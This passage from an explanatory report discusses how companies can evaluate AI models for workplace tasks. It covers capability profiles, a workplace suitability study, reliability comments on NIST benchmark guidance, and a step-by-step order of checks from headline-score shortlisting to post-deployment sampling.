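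The theory shows how a model can do well on average and still fail unexpectedly, but Gans doesn't measure the effect in real AI models. The theory predicts that unevenness will persist as AI improves because it assumes the points are randomly scattered, and adding more points at random shrinks long and short gaps in proportion. Developers who concentrate on the failures that users report would fill the long gaps first. Gans allows for this, and if the points were perfectly evenly spaced, the typical task would fall in a gap of average length.

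### Matching a model's profile to a job

A company could rely less on trial and error if it could compare what a job requires with what each model does well. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, based on ADeLe's way of rating what questions demand. Two AI models rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on 18 capabilities, such as planning and working memory. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight groups. They then estimated the abilities of six models from Google and OpenAI.

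They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of job. Each employee chose the five most important of 18 work activities, then divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most for each activity. A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by these points.

To validate the ability estimates, Prunty and colleagues simulated answers from 20 artificial test-takers whose abilities they had set. The estimates correlated with the true abilities at 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the capability group. But they used the same formula to create the answers and to analyse them, so this shows only that the method works if the formula is right. They did not check the suitability scores against results from real work. The scores aren't success rates, and the researchers recommend using them to decide what to pilot, not to replace a pilot.

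The results support using a single score to choose a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash consistently came second. Whatever the activity, employees gave most of their points to much the same capabilities, including planning, memory and language, so the ranking hardly changed. The clearest exception was that GPT-4o mini did best of the other four models at building rapport.

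The method is less suited to predicting failures on easy tasks, because people tend to overlook abilities they take for granted. Employees seldom chose object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, yet the six models were weakest on the group of capabilities named after it. An ability that receives no points doesn't affect the suitability score, and one that receives few points barely does. If an ability with 5% of the weight dropped from 4 to 0 on the study's logarithmic scale, suitability would drop by only 0.2, while the six models' suitability scores ranged from about 1.7 to 4.6.

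The profiles that Morris and colleagues want developers to publish could cover cognitive abilities, practical skills or the tasks customers use AI for. They think buyers would find practical skills the easiest to interpret, but lists of skills can be long. One US list has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A shorter list would be easier to read, but each score would average over many tasks and could hide an easy one that the model fails.

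The researchers also suggest tracking how the jaggedness index changes between versions and comparing a model's measured profile with what users experience. If users find more weak spots than the profile shows, they may be writing poor prompts, or the benchmarks may not resemble their work. A model could also warn users when a request falls in a weak area, or recommend a different model. These proposals are theoretical, and the researchers describe them as their own opinions, not Google DeepMind policy.

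### The headline score as a first filter

Defenders of the single score reply that no company can test every model on everything. If judging an answer takes two minutes, 3,000 trials of one model take 100 hours, and testing 20 models takes 2,000 hours. Using headline scores to choose three models to test reduces the total to 300 hours. The workplace study suggests that this shortlist would usually include the most suitable model.

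This is a good argument for using the score to choose which models to test. It is strongest when people have to read every answer, but if the tasks have fixed answers, staff can prepare a key once and a program can mark all 20 models. Bad candidates also tend to fail early, since a model that fails 1% of easy tasks has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the first 300. The shortlist shouldn't be too short, because a company that tested only the top scorer would never have considered B.

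A high score is a weaker reason to run fewer trials. On the Dutch word puzzles, the stronger model failed far fewer easy items. However, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US standards agency NIST, reports that between early 2024 and late 2025, newer models became steadily more accurate but only marginally more reliable. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models. Its reliability measure combines how consistent a model's results are, how well it copes with changes such as rewording, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. The measure doesn't isolate easy tasks, so failures on those may have declined more than the small reliability gain suggests.

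### What official guidance asks for

The Princeton researchers were commenting on a draft set of voluntary practices for benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University, evaluators should, under the draft, define what they want to measure, choose benchmarks that fit, and qualify their claims. The draft focuses on capability and treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty.

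The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to specify whether a model will assist people or work alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for unsupervised work. They point to aviation, where a system must meet reliability targets before it enters service, and those targets depend on the consequences of failure.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds at a task. A model that always fails the same 3% of tasks and always passes the rest scores 1, while a model with a 3% chance of failing each task scores about 0.88. Models that fail predictably therefore score higher, and a company can plan around predictable failures once it finds them. But the company also needs to know the failure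 rate, because a model that failed every task every time would also score 1.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to test under conditions close to real use, compare automatic marking with human judgement on a sample, and balance thoroughness against cost. It supports the defenders' view that automated tests can be useful for screening, and recommends periodic human review alongside them.

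The same document says benchmarks that are too easy are not useful for comparing models. That is correct, but an evaluator who skipped easy tests for that reason would have no evidence about whether easy work can go unchecked. The document also does not cover how to interpret results, so a company has to set its own pass mark.

A second NIST draft, from August 2026, is closer to what that decision requires. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that helps organisations build their own tests instead of using one-size-fits-all ones. This is all advice, not regulation, so each company still has to decide how many failures on simple tasks it will accept.

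### An order for the checks

The evidence supports starting with the cheapest checks and saving the large samples for work that nobody will review:

1. Use headline scores to shortlist several models, and ignore small differences between them.
2. Compare the models' scores in separate subjects or abilities with what the work requires. This can rule out a model that reads charts badly before anyone runs a trial. If a model does worse on easier questions than on harder ones, plan extra tests, as the MEDIRT researchers advise.
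3. Divide the workload by kind of task and cost of an error, and set an acceptable failure rate for each part.
4. Pilot each shortlisted model on about 300 real tasks, several times, using the same product and settings that staff will use. In the clerical test run by Zhang and colleagues, the median model got 99.2% of items right in the runs it completed but only 66.7% over all its runs. Have people inspect the failures to find wrong answer keys and separate random slips from repeated failures.
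5. Extend the trials to the size that the rule of three requires, but only for the kinds of task that will go unchecked. Keep people checking the parts that need interpretation. In the clerical test, the models copied the number of marks correctly every time but got the topics right only 88.2% of the time. On one question, four models replaced the examiner's label with their own, an error that is easy to miss because the result looks plausible.
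6. After deployment, keep checking a random sample. If staff check 100 easy tasks a day and the failure rate rises to 2%, they have an 87% chance of seeing an error on the first day. At A's rate of 0.2%, they would see one about every five days. When the developer updates the model, repeat the pilot and the larger trials, and include some of the tasks that the company had held back.
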